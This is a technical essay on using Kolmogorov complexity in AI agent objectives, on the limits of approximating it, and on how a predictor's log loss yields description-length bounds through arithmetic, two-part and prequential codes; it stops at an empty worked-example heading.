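# Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with prediction error in agent objectives: what is lost, what becomes unstable, and when the substitute still works

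## What is Kolmogorov complexity, and why would an agent's goal be written in it?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and it became the central quantity of algorithmic information theory, the study of how much information a single object holds. Researchers have since used it to define goals for artificial agents. One agent looks for data of high complexity, another keeps its own behaviour simple, and others look for data that becomes easier to describe as they learn. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so any working agent has to optimise a substitute, usually the error of a learned predictor or the output length of a compression program. How much is lost in the substitution depends on the exact definition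 of Kolmogorov complexity.

### Programs as descriptions

A string is a finite sequence of symbols. Bits are enough, since they can encode any other alphabet: a text, a video and a log of a robot's motor commands all become strings of zeros and ones. A program is a string too, one that a machine reads and executes. Most machines do one job. A universal machine can do the job of any other machine once it has a description of that machine as part of its input, and an ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal in this sense. Fix one universal machine and call it U. Then

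K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and halt. The conditional version hands the program a second string y free of charge:

K(x|y) = min { length(p) : U(p, y) = x }.

If y is empty, this is K(x) again. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, also require that no valid program be the start of another, so that U can detect where a program ends. Encoding a number n in this self-delimiting way takes about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits (logarithms to base 2), only a little more than the log n bits needed in plain binary.

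Three strings of a million bits each can serve as examples. The first repeats the pattern 01. A program that prints it needs a few fixed instructions and the string's length, and encoding the number one million takes about 30 bits by the formula above. For a billion bits of the same pattern, the instructions would be the same and the length would take about 41 bits.

The next string is the first million binary digits of pi. Its program is longer than the program for 01 because it has to include a method for computing pi, but that method has a fixed size, and only the 30-bit number grows with the string. K is therefore tiny here as well. This is harder to see from the data, because counting the zeros, ones and short blocks in pi gives the same frequencies as coin flips would.

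The last string records a million flips of a fair coin. In their counting argument, Grünwald and Vitányi note that there are at most 2^m programs of m bits or fewer, so at most a fraction 2^(m−n) of the strings of length n can have a complexity of m or less. Fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by even 20 bits. The shortest program for the coin flips therefore almost certainly contains them in full, and K(x) is about a million bits.

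The conditional complexity K(x|y) can be very different from K(x). Let y be the same record of coin flips with every bit inverted. Both x and y have a complexity of about a million bits, but K(x|y) is only the length of the instruction "invert every bit".

### How much the choice of machine matters

K is defined relative to a particular universal machine U, and a different machine gives different values. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, which depends on U and V but not on x, such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this using two programming languages. If a compiler written in LISP translates Java programs into LISP, then putting it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is longer by roughly the size of the compiler. A compiler in the other direction gives the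 opposite bound.

Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe this dependence on the machine as benign. That is fair for long strings. If the compiler takes 10,000 bits, the complexity of our million coin flips is uncertain by one per cent. But a robot's plan of twenty moves in four possible directions is a 40-bit string, which is far smaller than the same 10,000-bit constant. For any string s, we can even build a machine that prints s when its input is the single bit 1, and runs p on U when its input is 0 followed by p. This machine is universal, and on it K(s) = 1. Whether a particular short string is simple therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and so does the score that an objective gives to a short stretch of behaviour.

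### Agents, rewards and predictors

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. The agent may also receive a numerical reward at each step, and its objective is usually to maximize the sum of future rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase that sum. The agent's history, the full record of its actions and observations, is a string, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity.

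A predictor is a model that uses the history so far to predict the next observation, either as a single value or as a set of probabilities. Prediction error is the mismatch between the prediction and what happens. The usual measure is the squared difference for a value and the log loss for probabilities. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, so if it gave rain a probability of 1/8 and rain fell, the loss is 3 bits. Learning means changing the predictor so that its errors shrink. A reward that an agent computes from its own predictions, with no outside task supplying one, is called intrinsic reward.

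Kolmogorov complexity was used in agent theory before anyone made it a goal. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives each one, ν, a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so simpler environments start out more credible (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2017). AIXI maximises ordinary reward from outside, so K affects its beliefs but not its goal. The starting weights can still do lasting harm. According to a theorem in *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on software for such agents, one can choose a universal prior whose bias the agent never overcomes, though a passive learner would overcome it with enough data. An agent partly chooses its own data, so if it starts out convinced that some action is ruinous, it may never take that action and find out whether it is.

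### Three forms of complexity objective

The proposals that do put K into the goal come in three forms: seek complexity, seek simplicity, or seek a difference between two complexities.

The standard example of an agent that seeks complexity is the knowledge-seeking agent, which Orseau proposed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* as an agent that needs no teacher and has only its world to explore. In one version, as Aslanides and colleagues define it, the agent's utility is −log ξ(history), where ξ is the weighted average of the probabilities that all its hypotheses gave to that history, so improbable histories score high. A theorem about finite strings links this utility to K. If the average includes every hypothesis of a very broad computable kind, with weights like AIXI's, its negative logarithm equals K(x) up to an additive constant. The match is looser for an agent because its hypotheses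 also have to respond to its actions, but the goal is still to seek complexity.

Seeking simplicity usually means discounting a task reward. Stefansson and Johansson choose the action sequence a that maximises

total reward − β K(a),

where β sets the price of a bit of complexity. With β small enough, the objective picks the simplest plan among those that earn the most reward. It is awkward to optimise, and uncomputability is only part of the reason. Standard planning methods work backwards from the end, adding up what each step contributes. Stefansson and Johansson prove that, for long enough sequences, K does not split into a contribution from the present step plus one from the rest, so this kind of planning cannot handle it. A close relative, *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), has the compression program LZ4 do the scoring from the outset, and the reward goes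 up when the agent's actions compress well.

The difference form has two main versions. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, pays the agent for each bit that its improving compressor saves on the stored history. Strictly speaking the exact K of a stored history never changes, however much the agent learns, so the two complexities here have to be limited ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, use the length of the shortest program that produces x within r steps, and count how far it drops as r grows. The other version compares past and future. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, define an agent's interactivity as

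K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

This is close to algorithmic mutual information, a standard measure of how many bits one object saves in describing another. Grünwald and Vitányi define it as I(y : x) = K(x) − K(x|y*), where y* is the shortest program for y. Up to a constant, this equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), so x carries as much information about y as y does about x. If we condition on y instead of y*, as interactivity does, the symmetry holds only up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the complexities.

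The three forms reward very different data. The table gives rough values, worked out from the definitions, for the strings above and for one more string, 500,000 coin flips followed by an exact copy of them.

| String of a million bits | K of the whole string | K(second half) − K(second half given first half) |
|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | a few instructions plus about 30 bits | next to nothing |
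| Digits of pi | a program for pi plus about 30 bits | at most the length of a short program |
| Coin flips | about 1,000,000 | about 0 |
| Coin flips, then a copy of them | about 500,000 | about 500,000 |

An agent that seeks complexity would pick the plain coin flips, and one that seeks simplicity would pick the repeated 01. Past-future information is high only in the bottom row, where the second half is hard to describe on its own but easy to describe given the first half. A string that is simple throughout cannot score well, because its two halves cannot share more bits than either contains.

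### Why K and not entropy

Information theory already had an easier measure of information, Claude Shannon's entropy. It is the sum of p log(1/p) over all possible messages, and it gives the average number of bits needed to transmit a message from a source with known probabilities p. Entropy is a property of the source, not of any single message. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source that can emit only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if both messages are enormous and patternless. They also consider a source that emits strings of about ten quadrillion bits, with every string equally likely. Its entropy is about ten quadrillion bits, but one of those strings consists entirely of ones and can be described in about 55 bits.

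An agent has only one history, and its policy keeps changing as it learns, so it is unclear which probability distribution the history would come from. Kolmogorov raised the same problem about literature. He thought probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but questioned what distribution could have produced a given novel. For this reason, Lewandowski and colleagues prefer algorithmic information, which applies directly to a single sequence of behaviour and needs no distribution.

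K also covers regularities that frequency counts miss, because any pattern that allows a shorter program lowers K, even if no one has looked for it. Stefansson and Johansson's example is the sequence 1234567891011…, which has no apparent statistical pattern but can be generated by a very short program. They argue that good plans tend to have this kind of computational regularity because they are directed at a goal.

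K has little advantage over entropy when the source is simple and known. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the average K of messages from a computable source exceeds the source's entropy by at most the complexity of the source plus a constant. For a fair coin the two are nearly equal. K is more useful for individual sequences and for sources that are complicated or unknown, which is where most agents would be working. K does not separate meaningful information from noise, since coin flips score as high on K as they do on entropy. Schmidhuber rejects Shannon's notion of surprise because a screen of white noise is surprising forever and teaches nothing. That objection applies equally to a reward for plain K, so it is an argument for the difference form. Convenience is another reason to use K. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that they chose compression progress over its close relatives because it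 let them use the theorems of algorithmic information theory.

Unlike entropy, Kolmogorov complexity has no general method of calculation, because no program can take an arbitrary string x and return K(x). A search through all programs will find shorter and shorter descriptions of x, so it can approach K(x) from above, but there is no general way to tell when it has found the shortest one. Grünwald and Vitányi judge that in general no practically useful approximation exists. Stefansson and Johansson state their theory in exact K but run their simulations on an estimate of it. Lewandowski and colleagues note that complexity relative to a finite machine can be computed by trying every program, but that this would take more computation than the agent has, so they measure squared prediction errors instead. Schmidhuber acknowledges that there is no general way to find the shortest program, and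 his agent's reward depends on whatever compressor it has.

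## How closely can any algorithm approximate Kolmogorov complexity?

Searching through all programs cannot determine K(x), because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them, a limit known as the halting problem. *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) examines what this limit rules out and what remains possible. The paper uses plain complexity, C(x), which does not require a program to mark its own end. C(x) is smaller than K(x) by at most a logarithmic number of bits, and the uncomputability proofs work for both.

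### Why no algorithm computes it

Vitányi's first theorem applies to every algorithm, not just this search. No algorithm can return the correct value of C for every string in an infinite set and return nothing for all other strings.

Suppose such an algorithm existed. From the strings it handles, we could extract an infinite set A whose members a program can recognise. Now write a program that takes a number m, goes through A in order, and prints the first string with a complexity of at least m. It always finds one, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than m bits and so only finitely many strings with complexity below m. But this program, together with m, is a description of the string it prints. Writing m takes about log m bits and the program has some fixed length c, so

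m ≤ C(string) ≤ log m + c,

which is false once m is large. If c were 10,000 bits and m were a million, a description of about 10,020 bits would produce a string that has no description shorter than a million bits. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) traces the argument to Berry's paradox, in which "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words" names that number in eleven.

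The theorem allows an algorithm to be correct on any finite set of strings, because it can store a table of their complexities. For some individual strings, the value is also easy to work out. Vitányi measures the difficulty by C(C(x)|x), the number of bits needed to learn the complexity of x when x is already known. For a string of n bits this is at most about log n, which is enough to write down the answer. At every length, there are strings for which it is also at least log n minus a constant. For a million-bit string of this kind, the answer takes about 20 bits to write down, and having the string saves almost none of them.

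Given a string x, an algorithm can produce a list of programs, of a size quadratic in the length of x, that is guaranteed to include one whose length is within a constant of the shortest. But any algorithm that lists candidate values for C(x) and guarantees that the correct one is among them must produce lists that grow in proportion to the length of x. Ishkuvatov and Musatov, in *On Approximate Uncomputability of the Kolmogorov Complexity Function*, credit this second result to Beigel and colleagues.

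### Approaching the value from above

The search still converges to the right answer if it is run in stages. Each stage runs every program of length at most l(x) + c for t steps, where l(x) is the length of x and c is a constant large enough to allow a program that contains x and prints it. If any program has halted with output x, the estimate is the length of the shortest such program. Otherwise it is l(x) + c. The next stage repeats this with a larger t. The estimate can only fall, and it never falls below C(x), because there is always a program of at most that length that prints x. Functions that can be computably approximated from above in this way are called upper semicomputable. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) points out that the estimate reaches C(x) exactly after a finite number of steps, because its values are whole numbers.

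No algorithm can detect when the estimate has reached C(x). If a test could detect this, we could raise t until the test succeeded and so compute C(x), which Vitányi's theorem rules out. At any time, some short program may still be running, and it might print x on its next step or never.

The remaining error also has no bound. Vitányi notes that for every number of steps t and every margin ε, the estimate is still too high by more than ε for infinitely many strings. For example, a machine can print at most a million symbols in a million steps, so after that time the estimate for a string of two million zeros is still at its starting value of about two million bits. The string's true complexity is tiny, like that of the repeated 01.

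Allowing more steps for longer strings would solve the problem for the zeros, but the same problem would arise for other strings. The argument in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Solovay Functions* (2009) applies to every computable upper bound f, whatever its running time. Given n, a program can search for a string x with f(x) of at least n. The program and n together describe x in about log n bits, so the ratio of f(x) to C(x) grows without limit as n increases. The argument covers every lossless compression program, because the length of the compressed output plus the fixed length of the decompressor is a computable upper bound. The slack of such a code length is the amount by which it exceeds the true complexity.

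More encouragingly, Robert Solovay proved that some computable upper bound on K equals K exactly for infinitely many strings. This is consistent with Vitányi's theorem because no algorithm can list infinitely many of these strings. A code length can therefore equal K even if no one can confirm that it does.

### Why there is no useful lower bound

We can prove that K(x) is at most 500 bits by showing a 500-bit program that prints x, but proving that it is at least 500 bits requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running.

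Kolmogorov proved that any computable lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity C stays below some constant that is the same for all strings. Ishkuvatov and Musatov give a proof by contradiction. Suppose a computable function f never exceeds C but takes arbitrarily large values. For any n, a program can then search for strings with f(x) > n and print the first it finds. This program describes the string in log n bits plus a constant, but the string's complexity must exceed n, which is impossible when n is large. "At least one bit" is a valid lower bound, and an algorithm can improve on it only by raising it to some larger constant.

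This is consistent with the counting argument, which shows that a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. That argument depends on knowing that a coin produced the string. An algorithm given only the string can't rule out that it consists of digits of pi, or that it is the output of some other short program nobody has thought of. The slides *Approximating Kolmogorov complexity function* (2019), by Ishkuvatov and Musatov, make the same point about proofs, noting that many statements of the form "C(x) ≥ n" are true but none is provable beyond some fixed n. They add that even a method that only distinguished incompressible strings from strings compressible a hundredfold could be used to solve the halting problem.

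### What changes if some answers may be wrong

An engineer might accept an estimate that is a few bits off on most strings and badly wrong on a few. A trivial estimate of this kind is the length of x, ignoring any pattern in it. By the counting argument, the length is within d bits of C(x) for all but a fraction of about 2^(−d) of strings.

Ishkuvatov and Musatov asked whether any algorithm could do substantially better. In their definition, a computable function h approximates C with precision d(n) and error α(n) if, for all large enough n, the share of n-bit strings on which h(x) and C(x) differ by more than d(n) is at most α(n). They proved two limits:

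- If h is never below C, then α(n) cannot be o(2^(−d(n))).
- If h may be wrong in either direction, then α(n) cannot be o(2^(−2d(n))).

The notation o(2^(−d(n))) means a quantity whose ratio to 2^(−d(n)) tends to zero as n grows. Both limits require d(n) to be computable and to stay at least a constant below n, or below n/2 if errors can go in both directions. They also require that, for some constant c, d(m) − d(n) is less than m − n whenever m > n + c. With two-sided errors, 2d must meet this last condition instead of d. Constant precision d(n) qualifies, as does precision that grows like the logarithm of n or like a small enough fraction of n.

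The proof for upper bounds again turns a good estimate into a description that is too short. Sort all n-bit strings by h, highest first. At least half of all strings have a complexity of n − 1 or more, so h is at least n − 1 throughout the first half of the list. If the share of errors were below 2^(−d−k), the first 2^(n−d−k) strings could not all be errors, so at least one of them would have a complexity of at least n − 1 − d. But its position in the list describes it in about n − d − k bits, which is a contradiction for large enough k.

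Both limits are tight. Reporting the length n achieves the limit for upper bounds. Reporting n − d(n) achieves the two-sided limit, because it is accurate within d bits for every string whose complexity is between n − 2d and n. An algorithm can improve on these trivial estimates by a constant factor, but none can do much better by this measure, including those that search for the shortest program within a computable time limit.

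The measure gives every string of a given length the same weight, and nearly all of them are patternless. "Report the length" fails on compressible strings, such as text, video, and a robot's record of its routine. The result rules out a guarantee that covers all strings, or all but an exceptionally small share, but it doesn't show that gzip is no better than reporting the length on real files. For data from a specified class of models, Vitányi cites a proof that large errors become exponentially unlikely.

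A program with more built-in information can be more accurate on strings of one fixed length, since a complete table of their complexities exists in principle. Ishkuvatov and Musatov estimate that a program must itself have a complexity of about e − 2d to be within d bits on all but a 2^(−e) share of n-bit strings. Randomised algorithms are also limited. Epstein (2020), in *Approximations of Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers one that outputs 2^n different strings with a guess at the complexity of each. Almost surely, at least one guess is off by roughly n/2 bits, less a logarithmic term. Epstein also shows that a list of 2^n numbers with their true complexities must share about n bits of information with the halting sequence, the record of which programs halt.

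### Differences of complexities

An agent that seeks past-future information needs K(x) − K(x|y), where x is its future behaviour and y its past. Both terms have computable upper bounds. Write them as the true values plus slacks s and s′. Subtracting gives

estimate = K(x) − K(x|y) + s − s′,

and since nobody knows either slack, the estimate can be too high or too low by any amount.

A compressor that detects repetition only within its last 100,000 bits will underestimate the information shared between 500,000 coin flips and an exact copy that follows them. The copy takes 500,000 bits to encode, with or without the first half, because the matching passage is always too far back. The estimated shared information is therefore zero, while the true figure is about 500,000 bits. A compressor with a longer memory can overestimate shared information. If it cannot compress the digits of pi, and 500,000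 binary digits of pi are followed by the same digits again, it needs 500,000 bits to encode the second half alone and almost none to encode it after the first half. The estimate is 500,000 bits, but the true value is at most the length of a short program for pi. All four code lengths are valid upper bounds.

A cleverer method than subtraction would have the same problem. The information a string shares with itself is K(x) − K(x|x). A program given x needs only a fixed instruction to copy it, so K(x|x) is a constant and the difference is K(x) minus that constant. Any computable lower bound on shared information, applied to the pair (x, x), would therefore give a computable lower bound on K, and we have seen that all of those are useless. The search argument extends this to every pair. If a computable lower bound took large values anywhere, a program could search for a pair on which it exceeded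 n. The x in that pair would then have a description of only about log n bits, so it could not share more than n bits of information with any string, which contradicts the bound.

A ratio of complexities is no easier. The normalised information distance measures how different two strings are:

max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalized information distance between two strings is close to 0 when each is easy to derive from the other and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. In practice, people replace K with a compressor's output length and use the resulting distance to cluster music, genomes and network traffic. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2010), in *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable*, proved that no algorithm can approach the exact distance steadily from above or from below. The argument for "above" again compares a string with itself. The distance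 from x to itself is about 1/K(x), so estimates that fell steadily to that distance would give estimates that rose steadily to K(x), and K would be computable.

*The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) gives a short proof that this distance cannot be approximated from below. For large n, some pairs of n-bit strings have a distance of at least 1/2. If a program could compute estimates that rose to the exact distance without ever decreasing, it could search for such a pair and print the first it confirmed. But then both strings could be generated from n alone, and each would be easy to derive from the other. Their distance would therefore be close to 0, contradicting the choice of pair.

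Bauwens and Blinnikov prove that for any ε below 1/2, no computable function is within ε of the distance on all pairs, and neither is any function that a computation can approach from only one side. This limit is nearly the best possible, because the distance lies between 0 and 1, apart from small corrections, and a constant estimate of 1/2 is therefore never wrong by much more than 1/2.

An algorithm can keep revising its estimate of the normalized information distance both up and down. Terwijn and colleagues conjectured that no fixed number of reversals would be enough, and Ambos-Spies, Merkle and Terwijn (2017) confirmed this in *Normalized Information Distance and the Oscillation Hierarchy*. Bauwens and Blinnikov then showed that, for strings of length n, the number of reversals has to grow at least in proportion to n/log n. More computing time never worsens an estimate of K alone, but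 it can worsen an estimate of a ratio or difference of complexities, because a better estimate of one term may remove an error that had been cancelling an error in the other.

Terwijn and colleagues ask why clustering by compression works so well when the exact distance is so hard to approximate. They speculate that the regularities in natural data are mostly the kind that a good compressor finds, and that few are like those in the digits of pi.

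### The same limit in statistics

Replacing K with Shannon's entropy removes the halting problem but leaves a limit that comes from the amount of data. Shannon's mutual information is the average amount that one random quantity X reveals about another, Y, and someone who doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate it from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N independent samples and returns a number which, for every possible distribution, is below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 0.99. They prove that for N of 50 or more, the number it returns is, with a probability of at least 0.96, no larger than

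2 ln N + 5.

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits, however much information X and Y share. Certifying 1,000 bits would take more than 10^149 samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates a version of this limit as a required sample size that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

The proof uses the birthday problem. Suppose a source has an extremely large number of possible outcomes, and N samples from it are all different. A source with only some multiple of N² outcomes would probably also produce N different samples, and its entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a constant. The two sources cannot be told apart from the samples, so a method that must be valid for both cannot give an answer above the smaller entropy. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of X, so the same limit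 applies to it.

No amount of computing power would remove this ceiling, because McAllester and Stratos put no limit on how the method calculates its answer. Assumptions about the source could remove it, because the theorem covers only methods that must be valid for every distribution. The theorem also limits only what a method can guarantee, so an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested an estimator that subtracts one upper bound, the average log loss of a model that predicts X from Y, from another, the average log loss of a model that predicts X alone. On artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.29 nats, and with 128 samples per training step, it gave 104.18. Six methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.85 and 61.96. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method using the true answer, so these are best-case results.

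The subtraction worked even when the models assumed a slightly wrong family of distributions, though the data were still simple, with each coordinate of X depending only on the matching coordinate of Y. On pairs of related news articles, it gave about 120 bits. On randomly shuffled pairs, where the answer should be close to zero, it gave −2.38 bits, even though mutual information cannot be negative. McAllester and Stratos also explain why a large lower bound on entropy is out of reach, and their explanation applies equally to K. Such a bound would prove that no future model, not even a superintelligent one, could predict the data much better than present models do.

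### Consequences for the three forms of objective

Approximation works best for an agent that seeks simplicity. Suppose the agent maximises task reward − β L(a), where L(a) is the compressed length of its action sequence a. Since K(a) is at most L(a) plus a constant for the decompressor, a plan's exact score is at least its computed score minus β times that constant. The agent may overlook a simple plan whose pattern the compressor misses, but it will not underestimate a plan's complexity by more than the constant. This guarantee is useless for a plan of a few dozen bits, because the constant is larger than the plan.

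An agent that seeks complexity needs a lower bound on it, but compression gives only an upper bound. A string that compresses to a million bits may have a true complexity of about a million bits or only a few hundred, and no algorithm can certify a lower bound above some constant. An agent watching the digits of pi may therefore get the same score as one watching coin flips, even though a short program can generate pi.

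If an objective is a difference between exact K values, an estimate of it is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. Lewandowski and colleagues' interactivity is such an objective, so there is a fixed constant above which no algorithm can certify an agent's interactivity, however high it really is. Compression progress avoids this problem by comparing limited complexities, which a computer can calculate in principle. Schmidhuber's agent can measure exactly how many bits its improved compressor saves on the stored history, but it cannot determine from that number how far either code length is from K.

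## How does a prediction error become a description length?

A predictor's log loss, summed over a string, equals the length of a compressed version of that string to within a bit or two. Adding the length of a description of the predictor gives a computable upper bound on K(x). Squared error can also be converted into bits, but the conversion requires two numbers that the error does not provide.

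### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a sender transmits one of several messages as a string of bits, called a codeword. As with the programs in the definition of K, no codeword may be the start of another. This rule makes short codewords scarce. For example, using 0 as a codeword rules out every other codeword that begins with 0, which is half of the possibilities. In general, a codeword of l bits uses up a share of 2^(−l), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. This limit is the Kraft inequality. Grünwald and Vitányi also note the converse, that a code exists for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality. Since probabilities add up to 1, we can give each message of probability p a codeword of −log p bits, rounded up to a whole number.

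Rounding is wasteful if each message is a single symbol. A symbol with a probability of 0.9 should cost 0.15 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. The solution is to treat the whole string as one message. Its probability is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each symbol in turn, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x) = Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

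The right-hand side is the summed log loss. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) points out that rounding now adds at most one bit for the entire sequence. The data do not have to come from the distribution the predictor assumes, and a bad predictor still gives a valid code, but a long one.

### Arithmetic coding

A table of codewords for every million-bit string would be too large to store. Arithmetic coding avoids the table by computing a codeword only for the string that occurred, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains.

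Suppose a predictor always gives the symbol 1 a probability of 0.9, and the encoder uses it to encode the string 110. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities, with the lower nine tenths for a 1 and the top tenth for a 0. The first symbol is a 1, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.9. It divides this interval in the same proportions and keeps 0 to 0.81 for the second 1. For the final 0, it keeps the top tenth of that, from 0.729 to 0.81. The final interval has width 0.081, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, the probability of the string.

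The encoder then outputs the shortest bit string for which every binary fraction starting with those bits lies in the interval. Here that string is 11000, which covers the fractions from 0.75 to about 0.781. The decoder runs the same predictor, divides the same intervals, and recovers the symbols from where the number falls. It must also be given the number of symbols.

The log loss of this string is 3.63 bits, and its code is five bits long. According to Delétang and colleagues, the code length is the log loss rounded up, plus one bit, and the limited precision of 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic adds a negligible amount. On a string of a million symbols, the overhead is still no more than two bits. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a symbol to a file makes the compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that symbol a probability of 1/8.

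### The bound on K(x)

To recover x, the decoder needs the codeword, the predictor, and the decoding program, which has a fixed length. Together these form a program that prints x, so

K(x) ≤ −log p(x) + K(p) + c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor's probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi give a general version of this bound. If the predictor works on strings of any length, the description must also include the length of x, which takes about 30 bits for a million symbols. K(p) is no easier to compute than K(x), but any working description of the predictor can take its place, such as its source code and a file of its weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The bound will be looser, but still true.

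### Leaving out the predictor

Most reported log losses leave out K(p). The bound then fails, most severely for a predictor that has memorised its data. A predictor that stores a record of a million coin flips and gives each recorded flip a probability of 1 has a log loss of zero, although the record's complexity is almost certainly about a million bits. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the missing bits are in the predictor. Anyone who has it can try every string of the right length until one gets a probability of 1, so a description of the predictor also describes the string, and K(p) is at least K(x) minus a constant.

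Neural networks can store random data in their weights in practice. Blier and Ollivier cite experiments in which image classifiers learned random labels with 100% accuracy on the training set. The counting argument for coin flips also applies to random labels, so a training loss near zero on these labels means that the weights store them.

The log loss alone still bounds K(x|p), the complexity of the data given the predictor. This quantity is sensible if the predictor was fixed before the data arrived, but nearly meaningless if the predictor was trained on the same data, as happens when an agent replays its stored history to a model that has already learned from it.

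The predictor's size also matters less as the data grow. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), a study of language models, acknowledges that a strict count should include the parameters, but argues that their size is negligible when the model compresses a very large volume of data. One gigabyte of text would not be enough. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so even if it predicted the text perfectly, the model and the compressed text together would be larger than the original.

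### Two-part codes

The most direct way to include the predictor is to send its weights and then the data:

total = L(weights) − log p(data | weights).

The minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between statistical models, picks the weights that minimise this total. It picks a more complicated model only if that model saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description of the weights.

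L is hard to choose because a weight can be any real number, and writing a real number exactly could take infinitely many bits. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that a probability density over weights doesn't give a code for them until the sender also fixes a finite precision. Storing each weight as a standard 32-bit number is simple but wasteful. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million such weights would take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to send the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, without a model.

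Better codes give shorter lengths to weights that the designer considers more likely in advance, so the total depends on the designer's judgment. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that for any dataset, the code's minimum total is within a constant of the minimum of K(f) − log p(data | f) over all computable models f. No algorithm can compute that minimum, but Shaw and colleagues construct codes for transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, that approach it as the networks grow. They then tested one such objective on a simple algorithmic task. A compact solution they had built by hand scored well, but standard training from random weights did not find it.

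### Prequential codes

In a prequential code (short for "predictive sequential"), the sender and receiver start with the same untrained predictor and training procedure. The sender encodes the first symbol with the untrained predictor, both sides train on that symbol, the sender encodes the second symbol with the updated predictor, and so on. The sender never sends the weights, because the receiver always has the data needed to repeat the latest update. The code length is the sum of the losses, each measured before the predictor trains on that symbol.

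The sender and receiver must use the same architecture, starting weights, training settings and random seed. Delétang and colleagues therefore count the full description length as the log loss plus the size of the training script. Retraining after every symbol takes a lot of computation, so Blier and Ollivier send the data in blocks and retrain only between blocks. The labels of 60,000 handwritten digits take 199,000 bits with no model. Blier and Ollivier report 4,100 bits for their best prequential code and more than 8.6 million for a two-part code with 32-bit weights.

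A predictor cannot lower its prequential code length by memorising, because each symbol is encoded before the predictor has seen it. For a million coin flips, the code length will almost certainly be about a million bits or more, even if the predictor has stored every flip by the end.

The regret is the prequential total minus the final predictor's total loss on the same data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it as an estimate of the final model's description length, and describes it as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. For the predictor that memorised the coin flips, the final loss is zero and the regret is about a million bits, which is the amount of information it memorised.

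A prequential code encodes only data, so it isn't obvious that the regret measures the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this reading as a heuristic that had lacked a proof, and proves a version of it for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. For these networks, the regret is on average at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code that gives short descriptions to weights that training often produces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the area under the loss curve as a heuristic, and offers a more rigorous measure that adds up the differences between a teacher model and a student model during training. *Requential Coding* (2026) builds a code on the same idea. The student learns from data that the teacher generates, and the number of bits needed for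 each step is the divergence of the teacher's probabilities from the student's.

Prequential codes use more bits at the start, when the predictor has been trained on few examples. Blier and Ollivier describe a large image classifier that did better than uniform guessing on new labels after 1,000 examples, but took 5,000 examples to make up for the extra bits it had used early on. Switching between models during transmission reduces this early excess.

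The prequential code is the natural choice for an agent because observations arrive one at a time and the agent predicts each one before learning from it. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) makes the same argument for any system that keeps learning. The starting weights must be describable in few bits, as random weights from a known seed are. If the agent starts with a pretrained predictor, its summed losses bound the complexity of the new data only for someone who already has that predictor.

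### Worked example: 1,000 biased symbols

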